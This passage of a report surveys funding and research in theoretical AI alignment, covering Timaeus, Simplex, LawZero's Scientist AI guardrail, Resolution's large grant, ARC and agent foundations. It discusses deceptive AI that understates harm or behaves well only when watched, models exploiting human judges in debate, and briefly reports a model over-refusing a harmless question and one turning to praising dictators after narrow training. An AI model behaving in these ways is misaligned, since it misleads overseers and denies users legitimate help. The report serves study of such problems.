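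Hoogland and his colleagues also studied two small transformers during training, one with 3 million parameters that learned to predict text and one with 50,000 that learned linear regression (inferring a straight-line relationship from examples). They looked for the changes in geometry that singular learning theory predicts, and found that learning fell into separate stages. Some of the transitions between stages were "hidden", and nobody had identified them before.

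The theory helped the researchers decide where to look, and they found something there, which is more than can be said for many theories of deep learning. Their proposal was about phase transitions, which most people would take to mean abrupt changes, like water freezing. Some of the transitions they found were unexpectedly slow when measured in training steps, so the group began to call them "developmental stages", a term from biology. They argued that the transitions still fitted the theory's definition, which depends on the amount of data rather than the number of training steps. That may be right, but a hypothesis that allows both slow and fast transitions is harder to refute. Neither model was capable of scheming, so the experiment tested a measuring instrument without showing whether it can detect anything dangerous.

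Timaeus acknowledged that such basic research was only a means to an end. It planned to study how a model's internal structure affects its behaviour on unfamiliar data, and to apply the theory to goal-directedness and power-seeking. It expected both to take years.

### How Timaeus paid for it

The regrants and the $455,000 from SFF made up almost all of the $599,700 that Timaeus raised in 2023. A few months after its launch, Timaeus had six staff, paid well below the usual rates in AI safety, and enough money to last until October 2024. It was short of computing power and senior researchers who could lead projects.

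Timaeus returned to Manifund with *Addressing Immediate AI Safety Concerns through DevInterp*, a request for money to extend its funding from six months to about a year. Timaeus emphasised practical uses, promising to apply its research to current safety problems and to work towards tests based on an understanding of a model's internals. This did not mean abandoning the theory, but a group with six months of money left has good reason to focus on what it can deliver soon when describing its work.

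By the end of 2024, Timaeus had confirmed several of the theory's main predictions and applied its techniques to models with billions of parameters, according to a summary on Murfet's author page. Open Philanthropy made its first recorded grants to Timaeus, totalling $1.557 million, in January 2025, 17 months after the regrants. Good Ventures says the reason was that the theory showed promise for explaining how a model's training data and design determine the way it generalises. Manifund also reports a $2 million grant from Open Philanthropy in 2025. Timaeus merged into Resolution in June 2026.

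### Simplex and the shape of a belief

Adam Shai and Paul Riechers founded Simplex to apply computational mechanics to neural networks. Computational mechanics is a theory of which features of the past help to predict the future, and how those features relate to one another. Shai had spent years recording the brain activity of rats to find out how it produced intelligent behaviour. Riechers, a physicist who had worked on the limits of prediction, turned down a tenure-track post to join the project.

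An example of what they were looking for involves a machine that prints 0, then 1, then the result of a fair coin toss (0 or 1), and repeats this cycle for ever. An observer who starts reading at a random moment doesn't know where in the cycle the machine is, but can work out the probability of each position from the symbols read so far.

| Symbols seen | Next step prints 0 | Next step prints 1 | Next step is a coin toss |
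|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Two 1s in a row, for example, can only be the fixed 1 followed by a coin toss, so the machine must print 0 next. Each row of the table is a belief about the machine's hidden state. The three probabilities always add up to 1, so every belief corresponds to a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state.

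A transformer trained on the machine's output receives only the symbols and is rewarded only for predicting the next one. Computational mechanics predicts that its internal activity will nevertheless contain a copy of the triangle, with each belief at the right point. Shai and Riechers tested this on simple processes and found the predicted arrangement. In one case the points form a fractal, a pattern so intricate that it is unlikely to match by accident. Shai compared it to a Sierpinski triangle, which is made of ever smaller triangles, in an interview with Mahalingam (2025) in *Understanding intelligence*.

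The theory also predicts that a network will distinguish between histories that give the same probabilities for the next symbol but different ones for later symbols. For example, after both "1, 0" and "1, 1, 0, 1", the next symbol is equally likely to be 0 or 1, but the symbol after that is 0 with probability 1/4 in the first case and with certainty in the second. A network that tracked only the next symbol's probabilities could treat these two histories as the same. Simplex reported that, on data where different beliefs give the same next-symbol prediction, transformers represent the beliefs differently in their earlier layers and lose the distinction in the final ones.

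Participants found supporting evidence at a hackathon that Simplex ran with PIBBSS and Apart, which organises AI safety research events. One team found the same geometry in recurrent networks, an older design than the transformer. Another found that when a network is too small to represent all the beliefs, it represents a coarser version of them, as the theory predicts.

The long-term hope is to compare a model's beliefs with its output. Riechers told Mahalingam that without an understanding of internal activity people are "largely blind to the system's intentions". However, a belief about a three-step cycle is much simpler than a belief about whether anyone is watching. Researchers can check the triangle only because they built the machine and know its hidden states. Nobody can write down the process that generates English text, so researchers have no correct picture to compare with a language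 model's activity.

Simplex's founders acknowledged other weaknesses. Their theory applies most naturally to perfect predictors, which real models are not, and they had not yet shown that it works for the largest models. Even with these problems unsolved, researchers can use the theory to test whether popular interpretability tools, such as sparse autoencoders, recover the right answer on artificial data, where that answer is known.

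### From a speculation grant to the Astera Institute

In 2024 Simplex wanted to hire two scientists and two engineers for a year. SFF's speculators had promised it $30,000, which would have paid all four for about four weeks if each earned $100,000 a year. Simplex also had a seed donation from the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which later backed the Alignment Project.

By August 2025 Simplex was receiving money from the Astera Institute, an American research organisation that had not been a usual funder of alignment theory. The relationship has since become closer. Astera's staff page lists Shai as co-lead of Simplex, and its job advert *Research Scientist* describes Simplex as the team in charge of safety within the institute's programme on neuroscience and AI. The advert puts Astera's endowment at more than $3 billion.

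This gave theory a wealthy new backer that did not depend on Coefficient Giving. But another part of the same programme uses neuroscience to find ways of building artificial general intelligence. A better theory of how networks represent the world could also help that team, so Simplex's work might speed up the development of the systems it is trying to make understandable. Timaeus had raised a similar worry about its own research, though it thought the risk was low in the short term.

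### LawZero and Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio founded LawZero to build an AI that understands the world but has no goals of its own. Four months before the launch, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues argued in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (February 2025) that the worst dangers come from combining great intelligence with agency, the ability to pursue goals. AI companies train models to imitate people, who have goals, and then reward the models for getting results. Bengio's alternative, "Scientist AI", would estimate how likely statements are to be true. It could help scientists develop hypotheses and check other AI systems' proposed actions.

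The design first has to separate facts from claims. Suppose a seller claims on its website that a herbal remedy works. An ordinary language model learns to imitate its training text, so it may repeat the claim. Scientist AI would record only that the seller made the claim, and then infer what could explain it. If the remedy has a 10 per cent chance of working, and sellers praise 95 per cent of remedies that work and 90 per cent of those that don't, the claim raises the chance only to 10.5 per cent. A positive result from a clinical trial that detects 80 per cent of effective remedies and wrongly approves 5 per cent of useless ones would raise it from 10 to 64 per cent.

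These are ordinary calculations with Bayes' rule, the correct way to update a probability on new evidence. Scientist AI's central component, the Predictor, is a neural network trained to approximate them for any statement in natural language. For hard questions, a second component generates intermediate statements, like the steps in a proof sketch. The Predictor estimates the probability of each one, and people can inspect them afterwards.

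LawZero intends its training method to stop the Predictor from acquiring goals. If developers rewarded a forecasting model whenever its published forecasts came true, it could earn a reward by predicting a bank run, because publishing the forecast might cause one. LawZero would instead train the Predictor on a fixed set of data and never let the effects of its answers influence its training. The Predictor could still predict that an announcement would cause a bank run, but its training would not reward it for causing one.

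### The guardrail and its proof

Developers could then put the Predictor between an AI agent and the world. *AI Safety* (2026) gives an example in which the Predictor estimates the likely benefits and harms of a software patch, and how uncertain they are, before an agent can install it. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), the system compares the odds of harm if it acts with the odds if it does nothing, and refuses if acting would raise them too much.

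If the rule forbids more than tripling the odds, it blocks a patch that raises the chance of a serious failure from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. It also blocks an action that raises the chance from 1 in a billion to 1 in 100 million, though that increase hardly matters for most harms. Yet it permits an action that raises the chance from 20 to 40 per cent. Designers would probably want to limit the total risk as well.

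The guardrail is useless if the Predictor itself gives deceptive answers. The 2026 paper proves, under stated assumptions, that training is unlikely to produce a Predictor dangerous enough to cause a catastrophe. Such a Predictor would have to understate harm on many separate questions in a coordinated way. Very few possible Predictors do this, and training does not reward those that do.

Suppose a plot needs 20 harmful actions, and the Predictor misses 1 harmful action in 10. If its mistakes are independent, the chance that it misses all 20 is 1 in 100 billion billion. But if they all have the same cause, the chance could be as high as 1 in 10. The argument therefore depends on coordinated mistakes being rare. There is some reason to doubt this, because neural networks use the same internal features for many purposes, so one feature learned from human accounts of deception could distort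 many answers at once. Bengio and colleagues reply that their training would link such a feature to the answers only by accident, since it gives the network no incentive to deceive. Whether they are right depends partly on how well the system separates facts from claims, and the paper lists requirements for that step but gives no finished algorithm.

The theorem does not cover misuse or mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. A user could also turn the Predictor into part of an agent by asking it which action would most probably achieve some aim, and then taking that action. LawZero wants any such agency to be in ordinary software that people can read and the guardrail can restrain.

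LawZero's Scientist AI resembles ARIA's gatekeeper, but it would rely on a neural network's estimate about statements in ordinary language instead of a mathematical proof. The estimate would be much less certain than a proof, but the system could in principle judge open-ended requests, which Ammann thought unsuitable for formal guarantees.

### Who paid for LawZero

The Future of Life Institute, Jaan Tallinn, Open Philanthropy, Schmidt Sciences and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation donated to LawZero while it was being incubated at Mila, the AI institute in Quebec that Bengio also founded (LawZero, 2025). Fortune (2025) put the total at $30 million, 50 times what Timaeus raised in its first year. A Gates Foundation grant in August 2025 raised the total to more than $35 million, according to *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research* (Hemmadi, 2025).

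The Alignment Project's grant pays for practical work on two parts of LawZero's design. According to the UK AI Security Institute, LawZero is building a system that tracks where information on the web comes from and how far to trust it. It is also developing a pair of models that communicate in natural language, one proposing hypotheses and the other checking them. LawZero is only partly a theory organisation, because it has published a theoretical case for its design but mainly aims to build the system.

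Governments then became LawZero's largest backers. In a February 2026 declaration, Canada and Germany named its work as a possible area for cooperation (Government of Canada, *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance*, 2026). In September the two countries promised it "up to" 300 million Canadian dollars (LawZero, 2026), or more than US$200 million. *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (2026) reports that the money will pay for more researchers, an office in Berlin and dedicated computing power in Canada.

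LawZero said at its launch that it was a nonprofit so that it would be insulated from market and government pressures. It now stands to receive from two governments about six times what it had raised by August 2025. Canada's AI minister presented the investment as a way to strengthen the country's "sovereign AI capacity", which is a different purpose from making AI safe everywhere. LawZero would find it difficult to refuse if the two governments asked it to change its research, though they may never ask.

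### What attracted the larger funders

Experiments on neural networks seem to have helped Simplex and Timaeus raise money. Simplex had its main result before it asked for money on Manifund. Timaeus won its first regrants before its main experiment, but had applied its methods to much larger models by the time Open Philanthropy funded it. That grant fits Open Philanthropy's stated preference for theory that researchers test on real networks. Orthogonal and Dovetail can't easily offer funders the same kind of evidence.

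LawZero raised its $30 million without comparable results. Its 2025 paper made the case for Scientist AI without equations, and the formal safety argument followed a year after the launch. Donors could rely on the scientific record of Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in the world. A famous founder can therefore raise large sums for an untested theory, while unknown theorists with similar ambitions have to start with what a few individuals will give them. This is understandable when nobody can judge the theory itself, but it makes the field depend on which ideas appeal to famous people.

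The early donors were also not all independent of one another. Tallinn gave to LawZero directly, and he funds SFF, which gave Timaeus most of its first-year funding and whose speculators backed Simplex. Without him, all three organisations would have started with less money, and Timaeus might not have lasted long enough to attract funding from Open Philanthropy.

None of the three has closed, but they are poor evidence of a new theory group's chances of survival. Organisations that run out of money seldom publish an account of it, and these three are well documented partly because they raised more money. The two smaller ones also gave up some independence to survive. Within three years of their first grants, Timaeus had become part of Resolution and Simplex had joined Astera. Their research programmes continue with far more money, but neither is now a separate organisation that has to persuade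 several funders of its value.

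## Why did one theory organisation receive $160 million in 2026?

In July 2026 Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) agreed to give $160 million to Resolution, which was a month old. That was about as much as Coefficient's technical safety team had awarded in all of 2025. Resolution's founders argued that AI could now do much of a theorist's work, and that theory therefore needed far more money and computing power than small nonprofits could raise. Most of the public case for the grant comes from Resolution.

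### From Sequent to Resolution

Geoffrey Irving had been chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, whose alignment team ran the Alignment Project. On 10 June 2026, he and two members of that team, Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau, launched a nonprofit called Sequent with Daniel Murfet, Jesse Hoogland, Stan van Wingerden and Marco Cozzi of Timaeus. They then discovered that a friend had started a formal verification company with the same name about a month earlier. The new name, which Irving announced two weeks after the launch, refers both to a method of proof in logic and to a technique for simplifying the irregular shapes that singular learning theory deals with.

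The grant has a base of $108 million, and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power Resolution needs. The base includes a small regranting budget, which Resolution plans to spend on other groups' alignment research and on shared services that it also relies on. Coefficient Giving is its only funder so far. The grant was confirmed only six weeks after their first conversation, so the talks must have begun by about the end of May, before the public launch. Pirate Wires (2026) reported that Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, called the grant "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet".

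Much of the money will go on staff. Resolution's advert for philosophers, *Research Scientist, Philosophy Program*, offers salaries from $236,000 to $930,000. Even the lowest is around four times what PrincInt and the Fields Institute offered for their postdoctoral posts. If 60 staff cost an average of $450,000 each, the payroll would be $27 million a year, and the base would last four years with nothing left for computing. If computing cost as much as the payroll, the base would last two years.

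Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445* reported that Resolution had nearly 30 staff within a couple of months of its launch.

The founders wanted one large organisation partly because AI companies may refuse to share their best models with groups that can't protect them, and several research teams can split the cost of good security. The founders also thought one big organisation could raise money more easily than many small ones. Their scientific reason was that the teams need one another's results. Singular learning theory might identify when in training a small change has the largest effect on a model's behaviour, but not what that behaviour should be. Research on scalable oversight might identify that.

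### What "higher confidence" means

Before anyone trains a superintelligent AI, Resolution's founders want reasons to expect that it will behave well. This is difficult because good behaviour in one setting may not carry over to another.

Irving gave an example in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. At DeepMind, his team trained a model called Sparrow to answer factual questions, and it was fairly good at avoiding racist answers. After the team then trained it on some poetry, it readily wrote racist poems. Sparrow was weak by today's standards, and better models probably generalise better. Irving accepted this but thought AI companies relied too heavily on better generalisation. A recent Claude model had refused to discuss his rental contract because it wrongly classified his question as part of a cyberattack.

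He worries most about the change from AI that people can supervise to AI that they can't. Companies prepare for it mainly by studying the most capable models they can train, none of which is superintelligent. Resolution plans to add small experiments that reproduce one difficulty of superintelligence, and mathematical models of systems that don't exist yet.

Go shows what such a difficulty might look like. A program trained only to beat one weak opponent learns to exploit that opponent's mistakes and then loses badly to strong players. A superintelligent AI that learns from the approval of human judges could go wrong in the same way, by getting better at exploiting the judges instead of doing what they want.

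If the research succeeds, Resolution could tell a company that one training method handles a particular difficulty and another does not, and support this with a proof in a simplified setting and a small experiment. The company would still have to find out whether the result holds for its own models.

### Debate with a guarantee

One route to higher confidence is an asymptotic guarantee, a proof that the chance of unsafe behaviour falls to a tolerable level given enough training time and data. Resolution's founders give debate between AI systems as an example.

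A theorist starts with rules that make honesty the best strategy, as in the million-step calculation described earlier, and then has to show that training will produce that strategy.

Mathematicians can show this for some very simple learners. Imagine a debater with a list of N strategies, of which one is honest and the rest are dishonest. It chooses high-scoring strategies more often, and after each debate it learns what every strategy on the list would have scored, from 0 to 1. A standard theorem says that, with a suitable rule for choosing, its average score over T debates will fall short of the best single strategy's by at most

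√( ln N / 2T ).

If the honest strategy always scores at least 0.5 more than any dishonest one, a debater falls at least 0.5 short each time it is dishonest. An average shortfall of 0.005 therefore means it was dishonest in at most 1 per cent of debates. With 1,000 strategies, about 140,000 debates are enough to ensure this.

A neural network has no such list. If every setting of a trillion 16-bit parameters counted as a strategy, ln N would be about 11 trillion, and the same guarantee would take about 220 quadrillion debates. The learner would also have to keep a separate score for each setting, which no computer could do. Ordinary training adjusts a single network a little at a time, and nobody has proved that this leads to honest debate.

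Resolution's founders accept that no such guarantee exists for neural networks, and they don't aim to prove one. They plan to make assumptions about the training process, prove guarantees that follow from them, and use experiments to bring real training as close as possible to those assumptions. How much confidence the proofs give will depend on how close the match is.

The assumption that honesty scores higher may also be false. The obfuscated arguments problem, in which neither debater can find the mistake in a long argument, came from experiments with people. Beth Barnes, whom Irving had hired at OpenAI, asked pairs of people to argue about physics questions before a judge who did not know the answers. Barnes fixed several other flaws in the rules but could not fix this one. If the honest debater can't say where the argument goes wrong, lying may score as well as honesty. The margin of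 0.5 in the example would then fall to zero, and the theorem would no longer limit dishonesty.

Irving told 80,000 Hours that nobody can yet prove that scalable oversight works for a superintelligent AI, even in a toy model. Experiments can't show whether it works either, because current models lose accuracy after a couple of rounds of debate, whereas people can argue for hours.

Even a valid guarantee of this kind would leave some risk, because the few dishonest answers it allows could be the ones that matter most. The guarantee in the example also covers only the debates that took place during training.

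### Why proofs might make theory worth funding now

Irving's main argument for spending so much now is that computers can check proofs. AI companies have made the fastest progress on tasks where a computer can check the result, so theory could benefit from AI more than research that depends on human judgement.

Suppose an AI has a 2 per cent chance of proving a difficult lemma on each attempt. If the attempts are independent, 200 of them give a 98 per cent chance of at least one correct proof. With an automated proof checker, a mathematician has to read only a proof that passes, rather than search for a correct one among 200 that may all look plausible. The checker therefore makes it worthwhile to buy a lot of computing power, which is a large part of the reason for giving theorists much more money than they used to need.

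Resolution's founders pointed to an AI result on a problem that Paul Erdős posed in 1946, which asks how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős conjectured that the maximum grows only slightly faster than n, and eventually more slowly than n to any fixed power above 1, such as 1.01. AI disproved this, so for some fixed power above 1, there are arrangements with more pairs than n to that power, however large n becomes. AI has become much better at proving theorems since Resolution's launch, so this part of the founders' argument now looks stronger.

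But Erdős had stated his problem precisely, and few problems in alignment are as well defined. Irving expects people to spend much of their time looking for the right definitions while AI tries to prove conjectures or find counterexamples. He hopes the definitions will be fairly simple, because few leading theorists have looked for them. A simple mathematical model might take six months or a year to develop, whereas a deep new theory could take decades.

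He would like, among other things, a simplified mathematical model of how companies train AI, in which a system learns first from human text and then repeatedly from data it has generated itself. The model should reproduce some strange effects that experimenters have found. For example, when researchers trained a language model to write insecure code, it also began to praise dictators. If the mathematical model predicted when such effects occur, researchers could use it to compare training methods. AI could help a great deal once somebody had written the model down, but people would still have to judge whether it left out something essential.

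### Mistakes that no checker catches

Some of the best reasons for doubt come from Resolution's own founders. Irving co-wrote *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis and colleagues, 2026), which Pfau posted on 14 May, less than four weeks before the launch. The paper concerns research tasks that have no reliable test, such as deciding whether evidence from today's models applies to much more capable ones. An AI doing this work can make mistakes without intending to deceive, and people may not notice them.

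Suppose an AI proves that a training method always produces an honest model, and defines an honest model as one that never states anything it believes to be false. A proof checker confirms the proof. A model that meets this definition could still mislead people by leaving out important facts, and the checker would not detect this because the flaw is in the definition.

If an argument for safety depends on ten judgements of this kind, and each is right 95 per cent of the time, the chance that all ten are right is about 60 per cent. Asking another AI to review the judgements will help less if it makes the same mistakes.

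Irving also thinks AI companies can correct mistakes about a model's abilities more easily than mistakes about its aims. When DeepMind was developing the Go program AlphaGo, one version seemed superhuman when it played against other versions of itself but lost badly to a person. The developers noticed the problem and fixed it. Developers might not get that chance with a powerful AI that has the wrong aims. In Irving's illustration, each new generation of models has a 20 per cent chance of each kind of failure. Over five generations, a company would lose an average of one generation to poor abilities, but the chance of at least one disastrous alignment failure would be 67 per cent.

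Resolution's founders hope to catch more mistakes by alternating between theory and experiment. An experiment could show that the honest model in the example misleads people, and a better definition could then suggest new experiments. They acknowledge that their proofs will cover only toy versions of the problem, so even a formally checked proof will need experimental support. They also plan to employ philosophers to work out what concepts such as honesty should mean, and which conceptual work people should never delegate to AI. These precautions are sensible, but they depend on scarce human judgement, which money and computing power can't quickly increase. The ability to check proofs therefore justifies spending more on theory, but does much less to justify expecting a solution in time.

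### The Alignment Research Center's narrower bet

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is also growing, but around the single idea of predicting how a neural network will behave by analysing its internals. ARC describes its immediate goal as "outperforming random sampling". Random sampling, the usual method, means running a network on many inputs and counting the results. ARC's founder, Paul Christiano, returned as executive director in 2026.

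A single artificial neuron shows the difference. Suppose it adds two independent inputs, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and outputs the sum if positive, and zero otherwise. A short calculation gives its exact average output, 1/√π, or about 0.564. Estimating that average from 100 random pairs of inputs would typically give an error of about 0.08, and reducing the error to 0.001 would take roughly 680,000 pairs.

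The calculation becomes much harder in a deep network, because each layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs and are no longer independent. Errors can build up unless the method tracks how the neurons are related. According to MATS's description of their projects, ARC's staff develop methods that do this for simple networks and look for counterexamples where those methods fail.

If the approach worked for large models, it could reveal why a model gives good answers, and whether it is truthful only when its situation looks like training. ARC's researchers discard any method if they can think of a plausible way it could fail, so they can reject most ideas on paper. They accept that this may rule out methods that would work well on real networks.

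Christiano estimates a 20 to 30 per cent chance that existing alignment methods will break down before AI is broadly superhuman, and he sees ARC's work as a backup. He gives ARC only about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time. But he thinks that if the idea is wrong, ARC may well find out within 6 to 12 months. That would make the work unusually easy for a funder to judge, because it usually takes far longer to find out that a theoretical idea is wrong.

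ARC is recruiting a chief of staff and someone to lead its use of AI in research, and it plans to hire more researchers. Christiano announced these plans without giving a budget or naming a new funder. ARC still describes itself as small. The prize money in its 2026 contest was about a thousandth of Resolution's grant.

### Does one large organisation make the field more varied?

Resolution broadens the range of questions that alignment researchers study. Irving lists learning theory, scalable oversight, complexity theory, personas (the patterns of character that models pick up from human text), agent foundations and philosophy. He says AI companies do hardly any theory, so even one large theory organisation increases theory's share of the field. Resolution is also recruiting philosophers, mathematicians and physicists, which brings more disciplines into alignment research.

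But it reduces the number of independent groups. Timaeus is no longer a separate organisation, and the UK institute has lost several of its alignment researchers. Theorists who once won support from different funders now depend on one organisation and one funder.

The founders hope to limit this problem with a federated structure, in which a handful of research directors will each choose their area's direction, hire its staff and shape its culture. Irving told 80,000 Hours that he would keep several lines of research going even if superintelligence seemed very close. Spending more on one area eventually brings smaller gains, people will probably still disagree about how close superintelligence is, and researchers work better if they don't fear sudden dismissal. These are good reasons, but the directors still report to Irving, and their autonomy will mean little if he or Coefficient Giving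 can easily cut an area's budget.

Suppose, for illustration, that six separate teams each have an independent 10 per cent chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is then 47 per cent. If merging them creates a 20 per cent chance that bad management or the loss of the funder ruins them all, that figure drops to 37 per cent. The merger is then worthwhile only if it raises each team's chance of success, barring such a failure, to about 14 per cent. Shared computing and closer contact might well do that, since people in one building can talk every day rather than, say, every six months.

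Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, welcomed the launch in *Import AI 461* (Clark, 2026). He thought organisations like Resolution improved the chances of finding better alignment methods and, because they are independent, could raise the alarm if AI companies did something dangerous. Irving wants the organisation to publish obstacles as readily as successes, as complexity theorists do when they prove that a whole class of methods cannot solve a famous problem. A reader of Resolution's launch post called the plan promising but wanted more research on what goals a very capable AI should have.

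Some of the people who joined have reservations. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, Gillen announced that he and four other researchers would continue work in the tradition of MIRI. He was unsure how much AI would speed up their research and worried that automating alignment research might also make AI more capable. His best guess was that Resolution would avoid work with that effect, but he said that joining did not mean endorsing everything it does. The team could say this publicly, which is some evidence that the federated structure allows real disagreement.

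Another researcher's experience is evidence against this. He had accepted a post in agent foundations when Resolution withdrew the offer. By his account, its leaders feared that his controversial political opinions would put off other recruits. He concluded that it would be a worse place for open-ended thinking than he had hoped. Some commenters shared this concern, while others thought an organisation trying to attract newcomers had good reason to be cautious. Any employer may make such a choice, but it matters more when that employer controls a large share of the posts in a small field.

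Theorists can also work at ARC, Simplex, LawZero and the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI), an independent nonprofit whose founders include cryptographers. RESI aims to define safety precisely and design systems that provably meet the definition, much as cryptographers do with secrecy. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* is also looking for people to start new safety projects. That could create more organisations, but it would not make the field less dependent on Coefficient Giving.

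A large safety nonprofit need not rely on one funder. FAR.AI raised more than $30 million in 2025 from at least five funders, including Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and SFF, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*. Resolution intends to find more funders once it can show that AI-assisted theory works. If its early research goes well, it may try to raise at least ten times its original target of $100 million to $150 million.

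Much of that money could come from people who own shares in AI companies. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Berger expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, but only if Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares. Relying on these donors could be awkward for Resolution, because Irving thinks AI companies should already be slowing down, and a slowdown could reduce the value of the shares they would give away.

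## How much of the money reached agent foundations?

Agent foundations got very little of the new money until Resolution took on a team of five researchers. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which had specialised in the subject since 2013, parted with its team in 2024, and the former members had to seek grants individually. In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommended about $1.7 million for research in this area, roughly 1 per cent of what Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) promised Resolution a year later.

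### The end of MIRI's team

In its end-of-year update, MIRI (2024) reported $16 million in reserves, enough for just over two years. It expected to spend $5.6 million in 2024 and $6.5 million to $7 million in 2025.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares had sponsored MIRI's agent foundations team from the start, but as AI improved, they grew more pessimistic that this type of work would give significant results in time, according to the newsletter announcing the split (MIRI, 2024). Senior staff considered giving the team a new focus or making it an independent group that would raise its own money while MIRI handled the administration. They decided against both, and the team left at the end of June.

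MIRI now campaigns for a halt to the most advanced AI development. In the comments on MIRI's newsletter, a reader asked why it would not fund the research that people should do during a halt. Someone from MIRI replied that its leaders did not have enough hope in agent foundations in particular, but personally thought the work did more good than harm. MIRI still sponsors some other alignment research.

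Abram Demski, co-author of *Embedded Agency*, was one of those who lost their jobs. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Demski (2024) wrote that the decision and the search for grants and jobs had used up much of his research time that year. He had found no funding after more than a month and had opened a Patreon account to take monthly payments from readers. The highest tier was at first $50 a month, so he would have needed about 167 people at that level to bring in $100,000 a year. He has since mentored a stream at MATS.

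No institution took the team's place. Supporters set up the Agent Foundations Field Network (AFFINE), which applied to SFF on behalf of several former MIRI researchers. Someone involved later said it had received only fairly small amounts and that people were still applying separately. AFFINE has since turned to teaching. Its *Apply to Seminar to Study, Explain, and Try to Solve Superintelligence Alignment* advertised a month-long seminar near Prague in spring 2026, with free food and lodging and Demski among the mentors.

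### Grants to individuals

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) is the fullest public record of money for agent foundations. The table shows its recommendations for this kind of research, defined broadly to include John Wentworth and David Lorell's work on how different minds come to share the same concepts. The last column shows how much had already come from speculation grants, which a single person can approve.

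| Recipient | Recommended | Speculation grants |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Eisenstat's research programme | $593,000 | $20,000 |
| John Wentworth | $258,000 | $200,000 |
| AFFINE (two grants) | $244,000 | $20,000 |
| David Lorell | $230,000 | $130,000 |
| James Payor | $202,000 | $210,000 |
| CORAL, Vanessa Kosoy's group | $140,000 | $50,000 |
| Total | $1,667,000 | $630,000 |

The total is about 5 per cent of the round's $34.3 million, much of which was for policy, biosecurity and other work outside alignment research. More than a third of the total came from speculators, compared with about a fifth for the round as a whole. Most of that money was for Wentworth, Lorell and Payor, which shows that a few enthusiasts can make a difference to a small field's funding.

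Eisenstat had worked at MIRI on the foundations of reasoning, and half of his grant goes through MIRI, so the break was not complete. A year after MIRI had given up its team, SFF also recommended $1.6 million for MIRI's general support, almost as much as it recommended for all the researchers in the table combined.

Other grants were small. Longterm Wiki's *General support of Algorithm Design* lists a $55,000 grant from SFF to Orthogonal in 2023. AFFINE received $10,000 through Manifund to prepare an event. Dovetail averaged two full-time staff in 2024, according to a correction its founder posted under *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024*.

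The Alignment Project may also have funded some agent foundations research. None of the ten grants that its backers have described is for this work, but the other 50 could include one that is. The fund invited work on learning theory, and some agent foundations research would fit that topic.

### An agent whose model leaves out most of the world

Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda is the part of agent foundations that attracted government money. She first specifies precise conditions that would make an AI safe, then looks for algorithms that provably meet them. *My take on Vanessa Kosoy’s take on AGI safety* contrasts this with the more popular approach of starting from a likely algorithm and working out how to make it safe.

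One of Kosoy's main questions is what an agent can guarantee when its model cannot contain the whole world. Learning theorists often prove that a learner will do well if the truth is among the possibilities it considers. Kosoy argued in a talk at the University of Sydney that this assumption almost never holds outside toy problems, because the world is too complex to compute. A program running on one computer cannot hold an exact model of a world with billions of other computers in it.

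A small game shows the difficulty. A machine prints 1 on odd turns. On even turns it prints the result, either 0 or 1, of a calculation far too large for the player to reproduce. On each turn the player can guess the output, earning 1 point if right and nothing if wrong, or decline to guess and take 0.6 points.

An ordinary Bayesian learner has a list of complete descriptions of the machine, each giving a probability for every symbol, and it shifts its belief towards those that fit best. The true description is too large to be on the list. If the machine prints 1 on nine out of ten even turns for a while, the learner will probably settle on a description in which that rate never changes. It will then guess 1 on every turn and expect (1 + 0.9) / 2 = 0.95 points a turn. If the calculation starts to produce only 0s on even turns, the learner will earn 0.5 points a turn until it switches to another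 description, and the usual theorem does not limit how often this can happen.

Learning theorists have two standard answers, and Kosoy finds serious faults in both. One is to prove that the learner will find the least inaccurate description on its list, but that description may still lead to bad decisions. The other is to prove that the learner will do about as well as the best single policy would have done in hindsight. That comparison can mislead when the world reacts to the learner's actions, because a different policy would have led to different events.

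Kosoy and Alex Appel developed an alternative called infra-Bayesianism, in which a description may be incomplete. For example, it could be "odd turns print 1, and even turns could print anything". Mathematically, this is a set K of probability distributions instead of a single one. The agent judges each policy by its worst case in the set and chooses

the policy π with the highest value of: the minimum, over all P in K, of the expected score of π under P.

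On odd turns the agent guesses 1. On even turns any way of guessing could earn 0.5 points or less on average, so it declines and takes 0.6. It therefore averages (1 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.8 points a turn, whatever the calculation does.

If the even turns really do go on printing 1 nine times out of ten, this caution loses the agent 0.15 points a turn. The agent can recover some of this by learning. Its list might also include the description "each even turn prints 1 with probability at least 0.8". If that is true, guessing 1 earns at least 0.9 points a turn on average, and the theorist tries to prove that the agent will get close to this in the long run. Such a theorem needs only one description on the list to be true, and it still holds if that description leaves out nearly everything.

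Good performance in the long run is of little use if an early mistake is fatal. An agent that learns by trial and error may destroy something before it learns not to, and learning theorists call such irreversible events traps. Kosoy lists traps among the problems her group is working on. AXRP's episode on infra-Bayesianism explains that the same framework is also meant to handle an environment that can predict the agent's choices and reward or punish it in advance.

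### What ARIA's grant paid for

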